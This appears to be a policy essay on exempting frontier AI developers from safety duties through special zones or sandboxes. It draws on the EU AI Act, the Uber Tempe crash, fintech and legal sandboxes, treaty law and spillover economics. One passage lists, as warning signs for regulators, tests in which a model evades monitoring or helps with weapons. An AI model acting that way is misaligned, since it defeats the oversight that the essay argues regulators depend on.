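If Saltmarsh sells the model in the EU, it must meet the full European duties, and it cannot refuse to answer the Commission's questions on the ground that the zone's law allows secrecy. The zone gives it only some freedom before release. If somebody stole the weights a month before the European launch, Saltmarsh would probably not have to report the theft when it happened. Tamarack, by contrast, would have to follow its Californian framework throughout the period before release.

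The AI Act's relief for open-source developers does not extend to models with systemic risk, and a model can be placed on the market even if it is free. Saltmarsh would therefore owe the full European duties for an open release, in which it published the weights for anyone to download.

A developer that releases a model's weights could try to avoid EU duties with a licence that forbids distribution and use in the EU. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer can exclude the Union market if it does so clearly. If a company in Lyon then builds a product on the model and sells it in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider under the same guidelines. It would have to assess a model it had not trained and might not have the money to test. The licence would also not stop a criminal who downloaded the weights from using the model.

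Other laws might still apply to this release. South Korea could argue that it affected Korean users, and New York could argue that a download there counted as deployment. But a new company with little revenue would avoid New York's fuller duties, including the safety framework. Tamarack could not avoid its duties so easily, because under California's law, letting other people copy or modify a model is deployment wherever those people are. Nobody can recall the copies after release, so the duties that apply before release matter most.

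There is a real gap if Saltmarsh keeps the model to itself and uses it to trade shares, design medicines or build a more capable successor. Saltmarsh has no connection to the American states whose laws cover internal use, and its model has not entered the European market.

Selling the results might narrow the gap. If Saltmarsh used the model to design medicines for a Belgian company, the Commission could argue that this was no longer the purely internal use that Recital 97 exempts. But the argument would rest on a recital, and no court has tested it. The AI Act also covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, but this rule does not impose the frontier duties on the models behind those systems.

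Few companies could afford to stay in this gap. Saltmarsh would need billions of dollars from a source other than selling access to its model, so it would probably have a very rich owner or a government behind it. A government that wanted such a laboratory would not need a zone, since it could decline to pass a frontier law. A company is more likely to use the gap temporarily, working on a model in the zone for a year or two before selling it. During that time, its engineers could be using a more capable model than anything on sale, and no authority would be entitled to know about it.

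### Collecting a fine from a company with no local assets

A regulator with jurisdiction over a company cannot always make it obey. If Saltmarsh sold its model in Europe, the Commission could demand documents, order changes and impose a fine. But it could not send inspectors into the zone without the host country's consent. Courts outside the EU would usually refuse to collect the fine, because most countries do not enforce each other's penalties.

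Clearview AI is an American company that built a face recognition service from photographs on the internet. French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators have fined it tens of millions of euros under data protection law, although it had no office in the EU. Clearview called the Dutch fine of €30.5 million in 2024 unenforceable. The Dutch regulator said that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, and that it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

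An investor with an arbitration award is in a much better position. Countries that belong to ICSID must enforce the payments its tribunals order as if their own courts had ordered them, although some state property remains immune from seizure. If Tamarack won damages because its host country had ended an exemption, it could pursue that country's commercial assets in more than 150 countries, while a safety regulator trying to collect a fine from Saltmarsh would mostly be limited to assets in the regulator's own country.

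Regulators have more power over a company that needs customers in their jurisdiction. Clearview could ignore European fines partly because, by its own account, it had no European customers to lose. If Saltmarsh depended on European sales, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, and cloud companies and business customers with European offices would be reluctant to keep offering it. European courts might also be able to seize money that those customers owed Saltmarsh. Losing access to a large market would cost most developers far more than an audit.

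If Saltmarsh rented its computers from an American cloud company, the US government could also apply pressure by restricting that company, even if the computers were in the zone. Saltmarsh could avoid this by buying its own chips, but then it might need an export licence. Honduras was not among the countries covered by the 2023 licensing rules, so American control over chips would be weaker there than in Saudi Arabia.

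If the United States withdrew a licence, Saltmarsh's existing chips would keep working. The withdrawal would put pressure on Saltmarsh only when it needed replacements or a larger cluster for its next model. If Saltmarsh sold nothing and owned its data centre, governments would have almost no other leverage over it. This leverage would belong mainly to the US government, which has no frontier safety law of its own to enforce, so the conditions on a licence would depend on the priorities of the president at the time.

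## What happened when safety rules were relaxed in particular places or trials

No zone or sandbox has yet suspended a safety duty for frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence of what happens when one does. But governments have often relaxed other safety rules in one place, or for one trial, while keeping them elsewhere. Accident investigators and economists have studied some of these cases closely.

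### Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona

California has required a permit for testing self-driving cars on public roads since 2014. In December 2016, Uber tested its cars in San Francisco without one. It argued that the cars did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle because a person had to monitor them constantly, according to Fortune (2017). The permit cost only $150, but it required companies to train their operators, test in controlled conditions first, report crashes, and tell the state each year how often the automated system had disengaged.

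On 21 December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 self-driving cars. Two days later, Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require a permit for self-driving cars (Los Angeles Times, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*, 2016). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" (Automotive Fleet, *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*).

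Arizona's only requirement for Uber's automated system, under a 2015 executive order, was that somebody inside or outside the car should direct its movement if necessary, so the state did not have to waive anything for the company. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required developers to file a short written statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had a person in the car, so it filed nothing. State bodies told investigators that they had collected no information from developers to monitor safety, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

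On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, even if it would make the crash less severe. The system relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards where she kept the phone for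 about a third of the time the car was moving.

Uber had earlier removed two safeguards that might have saved the pedestrian. It disabled the Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

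The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators contributed, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It cited two other contributing factors: the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and "insufficient oversight" by Arizona's transport department. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review each plan. Twenty months after the crash, the state had not created such a process.

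| State | Tests with an operator, March 2018 | Tests with an operator, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permit required | Permit required |
| Pennsylvania | No state guidance | Voluntary permit; above 25 mph, a second operator or enhanced training |
| Arizona | No application or safety plan | No application or safety plan |

The case shows that regulatory arbitrage happens. After a company lost permission to test in one state, it was testing in another within days, and the second state asked it for no safety information.

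The Tempe crash is much weaker evidence that Uber's move to Arizona caused the death. Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh, Toronto and Scottsdale, and Fortune reports that it had returned to California in March 2017, a year before the crash, with a permit for two cars. The Californian conditions that the NTSB describes did not require a second operator or working emergency brakes, and the operator in Tempe had completed three weeks of training. An official reviewing Uber's plans might have asked about both safeguards, but nobody can know. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules made trials safer. It also noted the criticism that developers can improve their figures in California's count of disengagements by letting the software carry on when it should hand over to a person.

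The amount of driving matters too. IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber had 40 cars in Tempe, while California had approved two the year before. Even if the risk per mile was the same everywhere, a fatal crash was most likely where Uber drove most. Arizona's light rules may have attracted that driving, but if so, they partly moved the danger from one state to another and did not necessarily increase the total danger.

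The evidence is stronger that regulators missed safety information. Cameras inside Uber's cars recorded the operators, but the company rarely checked whether they were following its rules. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, though in 33 another vehicle hit the Uber car. Arizona had no procedure for collecting this information. The federal government invited developers to submit safety reports voluntarily, but only 16 had done so by the time of the NTSB report, while 62 held a California testing permit.

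### The British financial sandbox

Economists have measured the effects of the FCA's sandbox more carefully than those of most similar programmes. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, a 2020 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues examined whether entering the sandbox helped companies raise money.

The FCA picks promising applicants, so comparing companies inside the sandbox with those outside would mislead. It admitted companies in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the economists compared companies that had already entered with companies that would enter later. All of them passed the same selection. Their date of entry also had little connection with their age, location or other recorded characteristics, so the later entrants are a reasonable guide to how the earlier ones would have done without the sandbox. The FCA had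 accepted 118 companies by April 2019, and 56 of them were in the main sample. The rest included large banks and companies with incomplete records.

As a check, the study also matched 54 sandbox companies with 158 similar ones that never entered. Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. A company that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, an estimated increase of $700,000. Its chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of 6%.

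The 15% figure is less exact than it looks. Start-ups raise nothing in most quarters, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logarithms. This method is common, but it makes the size of the percentage depend partly on the units of measurement. Other methods showed an effect in the same direction, so the sandbox probably did help. But compared with this estimate, the British government's forecast that participants in its AI Growth Lab would attract 6.6 times more investment looks very optimistic.

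The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox companies were more likely to survive and obtained more patents. These are all benefits to the companies, and a product could attract investors and still lose its customers' savings. In the working paper, Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability.

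The study also does not isolate the effect of lighter rules. The gain was larger for small, young companies and smaller for those whose chief executive had a background in financial law, which fits the explanation that companies benefited from the FCA's advice. Investors may also have treated admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality. If advice and reputation account for most of the gain, a sandbox that relaxed no rules could produce much of it, which would support the European model of supervised testing.

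Hilary Allen (2025), a law professor at American University, reviews the record in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On*. She finds that the research shows benefits for participants but does not show whether their innovations help anyone else. The FCA's 2017 assessment was favourable on consumer protection, partly because officials had worked with companies to design safeguards for each test. Those safeguards show the FCA's effort, but the number of customers who lost money would be a better measure of the result. Allen also cites Doug Sarro's research on Canadian sandboxes for crypto companies. It suggests that a sandbox may affect consumers profoundly even after a product has gone on general sale, and a study that ended with the trial would miss those effects.

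### Complaints in Utah's legal sandbox

Utah has better evidence on consumer harm, though from a different trade, legal services. The state's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for these services in 2020, separate from Utah's AI pilot for prescriptions. The legal sandbox lets companies and charities offer legal help in ways that would otherwise break ethics rules or the rules against practising law without a licence.

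IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* reports that participants in Utah's legal services sandbox had provided more than 76,000 services by January 2024, and clients had made 14 complaints. Nine of these involved a defined harm to the client, or about one for every 8,400 services. Three audits of service quality found no material or substantial harm. LawSites' *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) had earlier reported a higher rate of one complaint for every 2,123 services. Even then, clients did not complain substantially more about participants than about lawyers.

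These results support relaxing some professional rules, but they have gaps. Complaints undercount bad advice. For example, a client who receives a badly drafted will may never find out, because the mistake appears only after the client's death. IAALS, a research institute that independently evaluates the sandbox, also designed the model Utah based it on.

The trials were also cautious. Lawyers were still involved in 79% of services, and the court had approved no participants in its "high-innovation" category. The low complaint rate is therefore good evidence about modest changes to legal practice, but not about software advising clients without a lawyer.

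### Labour standards in export zones

Special economic zones have a much longer record than sandboxes, and much of the research on them concerns factory workers. Many of these zones are export-processing zones, where factories make goods for sale abroad. Some governments excused these factories from parts of national labour law. If countries were in a race to the bottom, weakening labour protections to attract investment, we would expect workers inside the zones to be worse off than workers outside.

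Governments have often restricted workers' right to organise in special zones. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, has criticised these limits on trade unions for decades. Bangladesh, for example, kept ordinary unions out of its export zones. In 2004, after the United States threatened to withdraw trade benefits, it passed a law that let workers there form associations with fewer rights than ordinary unions.

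The evidence on pay is mostly favorable to zones. A 2008 World Bank review of zones found that wages inside were generally at least as high as those outside. In a World Bank working paper the same year, De Hoyos, Bussolo and Núñez estimated that Honduras's poverty rate would have been about 1.5 percentage points higher without its export factories. Most of the difference came from the jobs the factories created, and some from their higher wages.

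These findings count against the prediction that an area with special rules will be worse for workers in every respect, but they do not show that exemptions raised wages. Zone factories tend to be larger than other local employers, are more often foreign-owned, and in many cases supply brands that worry about their reputation. Such factories might have paid just as well under ordinary law.

Comparable figures on injuries are scarcer than those on pay. Bangladesh's worst factory disaster, the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in April 2013, killed more than 1,100 people. The building was outside the export zones and subject to ordinary building and labour law, but the authorities had not enforced it. UN Trade and Development argued in its 2019 *World Investment Report* that inspection can be easier and cheaper inside a zone because the factories are close together. A zone with its own inspectors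 could well be safer than a district with better laws that nobody enforces.

The restrictions on unions still matter for safety. Cracks had appeared in Rana Plaza the day before it collapsed, and managers ordered people back to work. Workers without a union find it harder to refuse such an order, whether or not they are in a zone. An exemption from a rule can therefore weaken safety even if the rule is not about buildings or machines.

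The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 is a rule of this kind. If a zone kept every testing requirement but let employers fire people who reported catastrophic risks, officials might learn much less about what the tests found.

### What transfers to frontier AI

In the Uber case, the harm was local and easy to observe. Police reached the scene within six minutes, and the car had recorded what its software did. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash significantly influenced the guidance they published that July. When Uber resumed testing in December, it put two operators in each car and drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A woman had died, but regulators and the company could find out why and change their practices before the same fault killed many more people.

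Severe harm from a frontier model may give no such warning. Suppose Tamarack tests a new model in a zone for a year under relaxed security rules, and thieves copy its weights in the third month. The original files are still there, so the company may not notice. The trial ends with no reported incidents, and the officials who granted the exemption count it as a success. Two years later, somebody in another country uses the copy to attack hospitals. Investigators may never trace the attack to the zone, and the people who bore the risk had no say in the exemption.

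A trial without a severe accident would be weak evidence of safety even if every accident were immediate and obvious. If each trial independently has probability *p* of a severe accident, the probability that *n* trials all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the risk is the largest *p* at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. It is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

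If 30 trials end without a severe accident, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per trial at 3/30, or 10%. The exact limit is 9.5%. Thirty companies could finish their trials without a severe accident even if each faced a risk of nearly one in ten. If a government then offered the same exemption to 100 more companies, that record would be compatible with nine or ten severe accidents among them.

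The true risk could be as high as the bound or as low as one in a million, and 30 clean trials cannot distinguish between the two. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials, and only a handful of companies train frontier models.

Uber's record shows how slowly this kind of evidence builds up. Before the crash, its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, without killing anyone. By the rule of three, this record could not exclude a rate of one death every 187,000 miles. That is more than 400 times the rate for Americans driving ordinary cars, who cause roughly one death every 85 million miles.

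The calculation also favours Uber because the runs were not alike. Each car carried two people for most of the programme, so the early runs provided little evidence about the safety of using a single operator. Frontier trials would have the same problem, since the thirtieth model would probably be more capable than the first. The trials might also not be independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and a flaw they all overlooked could affect every model. Allen also points out that sandbox participants are not representative of their industry, so the companies that volunteer for supervision may be safer than those that join once the exemption is open to everyone.

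A long period without incident can increase the danger. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought this record helped explain why she had stopped watching the road, and that Uber had removed the second operator because the tests were going so well.

Trials can produce better evidence if officials count warning signs as well as disasters. In Tempe, a weekly check of the camera footage would probably have found operators looking at their phones long before anyone died. For a frontier model, warning signs include attempted thefts of its weights and tests in which it evades monitoring or gives useful help with a weapon. Thirty trials are enough to learn something about an event that occurs in one trial out of five, although nobody yet knows how well such events predict a catastrophe. Officials would learn about them mainly through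 incident reports, risk assessments and audits. If the zone had excused Tamarack from those duties, the absence of problems in its year-end report might mean only that nobody had checked for them.

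## The case for the same rules everywhere, and the case for exceptions

Earlier relaxations provide too little evidence to settle how dangerous an exemption for frontier AI would be, so much of the dispute is about whether a safety law should apply in the same way throughout a country. Treaties, EU law and trade agreements already contain rules on this. They mostly stop a state from excluding part of its territory from a commitment it has made to others, but they allow considerable variation in how it meets that commitment.

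### Treaties and a state's whole territory

Under Article 29 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty "is binding upon each party in respect of its entire territory" unless a different intention appears. Article 27 adds that a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If a government had promised other countries in a treaty that it would make AI developers secure their model weights, and thieves then copied a model from an exempt zone, the government could not defend itself by citing the statute that created the zone. The convention has 118 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States is not one of them, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

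Tribunals have applied the default even to territories with their own legal systems. Cambridge International Law Journal's *Symposium on the VCLT, ILC and Investor-State Disputes* describes a claim that Sanum, a company from Macao, brought against Laos under an investment treaty between China and Laos. The two countries signed the treaty in 1993, when Portugal still controlled Macao. The treaty did not mention Macao, which has its own laws and had made its own investment treaties, but the tribunal held that the treaty covered Macao. A zone like Próspera has much less independence than Macao, so a treaty that did not mention it would almost certainly apply there.

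States can avoid this result by specifying in advance which territories a treaty covers. New Zealand excluded the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau from the ICSID convention on investment disputes. British investment treaties normally cover only Great Britain and Northern Ireland until both parties agree to extend them. A company from the British Virgin Islands lost a case against Senegal because the treaty had not been extended to the islands. Governments negotiating a frontier safety treaty could exclude their compute zones in the same way, if the other parties accepted it.

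Article 29 also lets a state meet a treaty obligation in different ways in different places. A treaty that required "adequate" security for model weights would bind the whole country, but the government could still set stricter rules for a 5-gigawatt cluster than for a university laboratory. Doehring's *The Scope of the Territorial Application of Treaties* quotes a 1966 draft under which "the application" of a treaty extended to the entire territory. The final text refers instead to what binds the state, which makes it a little clearer that the same obligation does not require identical local rules.

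### The Council of Europe's AI convention

No treaty in force imposes frontier safety duties. The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which reports an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed. Portfolio explains that signatories must already avoid steps that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty does not yet fully bind them.

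When a state signs or ratifies the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), Article 32 lets it specify the territories where the convention will apply. But according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), excluding part of its territory "without valid reason" would go against the convention's purpose. Wanting to attract AI companies is not obviously a valid reason.

However, the report's examples of valid reasons are a different legal status and a different legal system in the matters the convention covers. The drafters probably had in mind places such as overseas territories, but a government could set up a zone with its own AI law and cite that law as its reason for excluding the zone. A court ought to reject this, because otherwise any state could create its own excuse. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, so the point remains open.

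Federal countries have more flexibility under Article 33, which lets them reserve the right to take on obligations only so far as their constitutions allow, provided the convention applies to the central government. The federal government must then encourage its states to comply, but need not force them.

Article 13 calls on governments to enable, "as appropriate", controlled environments in which developers can test AI systems under official supervision. The explanatory report mentions regulatory sandboxes and no-action letters, in which a regulator tells a company how it intends to treat a product. The convention is therefore compatible with sandboxes and some enforcement relief, provided they avoid harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A sandbox that removed the safeguards against such harm would be hard to defend under Article 13.

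Even in force, the convention would not protect safety obligations on frontier AI very well. It does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer in a special zone could therefore train and study an unreleased model largely outside the convention, even though theft of the model's weights matters a great deal at that stage. The convention also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security. For private companies, states may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

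### Stricter uniformity in the European Union

EU regulations leave governments much less choice. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state. It becomes law without a national statute, so a national parliament cannot exempt a zone by limiting where such a statute applies.

The Court of Justice enforced this rule against the United Kingdom in 1979. A regulation required lorries to carry tachographs, devices that record how long a driver has been driving. The British government made them voluntary and argued that requiring them would provoke strikes. The court held that a member state may not apply a regulation selectively, and that practical difficulties do not entitle it to opt out. If Ireland declared a zone near Dublin exempt from the AI Act's frontier duties, the same reasoning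 would apply, and Irish courts would have to ignore the exemption.

Variation is lawful where the regulation provides for it, as the AI Act does for sandboxes. EU law also has territorial limits. Greenland belongs to the Danish realm but left the European Community in 1985, and EU regulations do not normally apply there. A company could train a model in Greenland without the AI Act applying as local law, but it would gain little if it then sold the model in Paris, because the Act's duties apply to the release.

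### China's promise to the World Trade Organization

China made the best-known promise about special zones when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Other members worried that local officials would undo in the zones what Beijing had agreed. The WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) therefore applies the trade rules to China's whole customs territory, explicitly including its special economic zones. China must administer its national and local trade-related laws in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable manner". It also had to create a way for companies and individuals to report uneven treatment to the national authorities.

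The zones survived, because the protocol regulates them without abolishing them. China may still offer special taxes and rules there if it meets three conditions:

- It must notify the WTO of each zone's boundaries and rules, and of any change within 60 days.
- It must respect the WTO's rules against discrimination when it gives companies in a zone preferential treatment.
- When imported products move from a zone into the rest of China, it must charge the duties and apply the restrictions that it normally applies to imports.

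The promise covers only measures that concern or affect trade or foreign exchange. An exemption from an AI safety law might be covered if it affected the sale of AI services abroad. Even then, China could probably satisfy the rules against discrimination by exempting foreign and Chinese developers on equal terms. The protocol protects foreign competitors but not people whom an unsafe model might harm.

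The condition on imported products is more instructive because it lets a zone have different rules but removes the advantage they give when products cross the zone's border. The AI Act similarly applies the same duties to any model sold in Europe, wherever the company trained it. But nobody can stop a stolen model file at the border the way customs officers can stop a container.

### Harm that leaves the zone

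The main argument for applying the same safety obligations to frontier AI everywhere is that the harm would not stay where the exemption applied. Someone who copies a model in one country can use it in any other.

Defenders of local experiments often quote Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice. In a 1932 dissent defending Oklahoma's power to require a licence to sell ice, he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That last condition matters here, and the economist Wallace Oates stated it more formally in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If a policy's effects stay within each locality, and central provision is no cheaper, letting each locality choose its own level of provision does at least as well as imposing one level on all. If the effects spill over, that conclusion no longer follows.

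Some evidence suggests that governments behave as this theory predicts. In a 2005 paper, Hilary Sigman, an economist at Rutgers University, studied rivers in the United States, where some states had taken over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government. She estimated that water quality was about 4% worse downstream of those states, which suggests that they were laxer about pollution that flowed to their neighbours. The effect was modest, though in this case the neighbours could measure the pollution that reached them.

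In the spillover argument, let *b* be the gain from an exemption to a zone's government and the companies there. Let *H* be the expected harm the exemption adds worldwide, and let *s* be the share of that harm that falls inside the zone. The zone's own expected loss is *sH*, so a zone that considers only itself grants the exemption when *b* > *sH*. If *b* is also less than *H*, the exemption does more harm than good overall.

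In a hypothetical example, an exemption gains the zone *b* = $100 million and causes an expected harm of *H* = $1 billion, of which the zone bears *s* = 5%. The harm might be an extra 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The zone's expected loss is $50 million, so it expects to come out $50 million ahead and grants the exemption. People elsewhere lose $950 million on average, which leaves the world as a whole $900 million worse off. The zone would refuse only if it bore more than 10% of the harm.

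A defender of the zone can argue that *H* may be smaller than assumed. It counts only the harm that the exemption adds, and the theft of a model adds little if an equally capable one is already free to download. Benefits can also spill over, so a zone that considers only its own gains and losses may be too strict instead of too lax. Suppose an exemption would bring the zone $30 million and bring patients elsewhere $1.2 billion in better medicines, with the same *H* and *s*. The zone would refuse it because its own expected loss is $50 million, although the world would gain $230 million.

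This reply is persuasive when a duty keeps a useful product off the market, but most frontier duties don't do that. The American state laws, for example, do not require official approval before release. Exempting Tamarack from reporting a theft would save it some trouble and embarrassment but would not produce a medicine. The gain may also be smaller than the zone's officials think. If $80 million of the $100 million comes from investment that would otherwise have gone to the next region, the world gains only $20 million.

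### What liability and agreements change

Liability would make the zone take more of the harm into account. If the zone and its companies had to compensate everybody outside, the exemption would cost them the full $1 billion and they would refuse it. In this illustration, even paying just over 5.3% of the outside losses, or about $50 million, would cancel the zone's profit.

That result depends on whether the zone and its companies can pay. The disaster would cost people outside the zone $95 billion. If courts could seize only $2 billion, a 1% chance of losing it would add $20 million to the zone's expected costs, bringing them to $70 million. That is still less than the $100 million gain, so the zone would grant the exemption. It would refuse only if it stood to lose more than $5 billion. Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, called this the "judgment proof problem" in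 1986: someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to prevent it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed two ways to strengthen liability. Courts could award punitive damages in smaller accidents where the developer's conduct also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, and legislatures could require insurance. Both would increase what developers might have to pay before a disaster happened. But victims would still have to trace the harm to the developer, which would be hard if the model had been stolen without anyone noticing. Liability would therefore work less well in a zone that also excused developers from keeping records and reporting incidents.

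Governments could instead agree not to grant exemptions. Suppose there are 20 identical zones, each bearing 5% of any harm and each considering the exemption above. The table gives the result for one zone, assuming the harms simply add up.

| One zone's choice | The other 19 keep the duty | The other 19 grant exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the duty | 0 | −$950 million |
| Grant an exemption | +$50 million | −$900 million |

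Each zone is $50 million better off granting the exemption, whatever the others do. But if all 20 grant it, each loses $900 million. They would all gain from an agreement to keep the duty, though each would have an incentive to break it.

A penalty of slightly more than $50 million would remove the temptation to break the agreement if the other signatories always discovered a breach. If they discovered only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million, so the agreement would need inspections or reports as well as fines. Article 29 of the Vienna Convention would help, because a government that signed for its whole territory could not allow the forbidden exemption in one province, but the agreement would not bind a country that never signed.

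### Other reasons for uniform duties

A second worry is that developers will move to wherever the rules are lightest and that governments will weaken their laws to keep them. Companies do sometimes move, as Uber did to Arizona. But large markets can also lead to stricter rules, as the political scientist David Vogel described in *Trading Up* (1995). Carmakers accepted California's strict emission standards because they wanted to sell cars there, and other states later adopted the same standards.

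Vogel's reply is fairly strong for frontier models that developers mean to sell, since Europe and the large American states are markets too valuable to give up. It is weaker for duties that apply before release, because a company could avoid them by developing the model in a foreign zone and still sell to those customers later. But the company would also have to move its people, and persuading several hundred researchers to leave San Francisco is much harder than renting a data centre abroad. Relocation is therefore probably a smaller danger for frontier AI than for factories, at least until a zone attracts the researchers too.

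Companies that comply may also lose ground to those that do not. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger is greater when there are more teams and when they are more hostile to each other. An exemption for one developer could similarly increase the danger by giving its rivals a reason to drop any precautions that the law did not require of them.

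The best answer is that current duties take up little of a large developer's time. Tamarack can write its framework and prepare its incident reports while it trains the model, so an exempt rival would gain perhaps days or weeks. A duty to build defences against state hackers, by contrast, might delay a model by months. But this answer also weakens the case for an exemption, because a company has little to gain from escaping duties that take so little time.

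A separate concern is fairness to the people who live in a zone, who would bear risks that the law protects their fellow citizens from. Paul Romer, the economist who popularised the idea of "charter cities" with their own rules, wanted to build them on empty land so that only people who chose the rules would live under them. That consent would justify a good deal if the danger were local, as with fumes from a gas plant. But a frontier model exposes residents to barely more risk than anyone else. People outside the zone have the stronger complaint, because no vote or contract inside it can give their consent.

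Exempt sites can also weaken monitoring everywhere else. Suppose hackers use the same trick against four developers over six months, starting with one in an exempt zone. If that developer has no duty to report the attack, officials learn nothing from it and cannot warn the other three. A zone could avoid this problem by still requiring incident reports while relaxing other duties, and a well-run sandbox may give officials more information than they normally get. The argument is therefore close to decisive against exemptions from reporting, but much weaker against other exemptions, such as letting a developer replace one evaluation method with another.

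### How far the case for exceptions reaches

Driverless vehicles and delivery robots have a case for exemptions because legislators wrote the rules before the technology existed. That argument doesn't apply to frontier AI duties, which are only a few years old. Their thresholds may still become outdated, because developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations as training methods improve. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may therefore come to miss dangerous models. That would be a reason to revise the threshold for everyone, and the revision would more often bring companies under the duties than release them.

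A more promising argument is that governments learn from trials. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can easily change a technology early on, when its harms are unknown, but that change is difficult and expensive by the time they are clear. Controlled trials provide some knowledge of those harms early. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that regulators can use trials to compare approaches, and that some risks can only be dealt with effectively at the design stage.

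These benefits mostly come from supervised testing, which a developer can do while its safety duties remain in force. Lifting a duty in a trial would add information only about what happens without it, and a few trials reveal little about rare catastrophes. Trials could be more useful for studying events that happen often. For example, a regulator could learn within a year whether examiners with continuous access to a developer's systems find more security faults than an annual audit does.

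Other writers see competition between governments as healthy. In *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), the law professor Richard Revesz challenged the belief that American states would inevitably race to weaken environmental standards. A state that accepts more pollution in return for more jobs may be giving its residents what they want, and a uniform rule could leave them worse off. Revesz treated pollution that crosses state borders as a separate problem that could justify federal rules. His argument therefore supports competition over tax, land and electricity for data centres, but offers little support for competing through looser rules against the theft of model weights, because most victims would live outside the competing states.

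Small firms have a stronger complaint in most industries. Compliance has fixed costs, and a $5 million cost is 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million but only 0.05% for Tamarack. The Council of Europe's report recommends sandboxes partly because smaller companies lack the resources to work out how to comply.

But few small firms can afford to train a frontier model. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 7,900 chips a year. The Institute for Progress estimated a yearly cost of about $11,800 per chip, including electricity, which puts the final run alone at roughly $93 million. The American laws also exempt small companies from their fuller duties. The complaint is stronger in Europe, where the threshold is one-tenth as high and implies a cost nearer $9 million, or less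 on newer chips. A start-up could plausibly spend that and then struggle to pay for the required evaluations. But a model's danger does not depend on the size of the company that made it, and free advice or shared testing facilities would help the start-up without exempting it.

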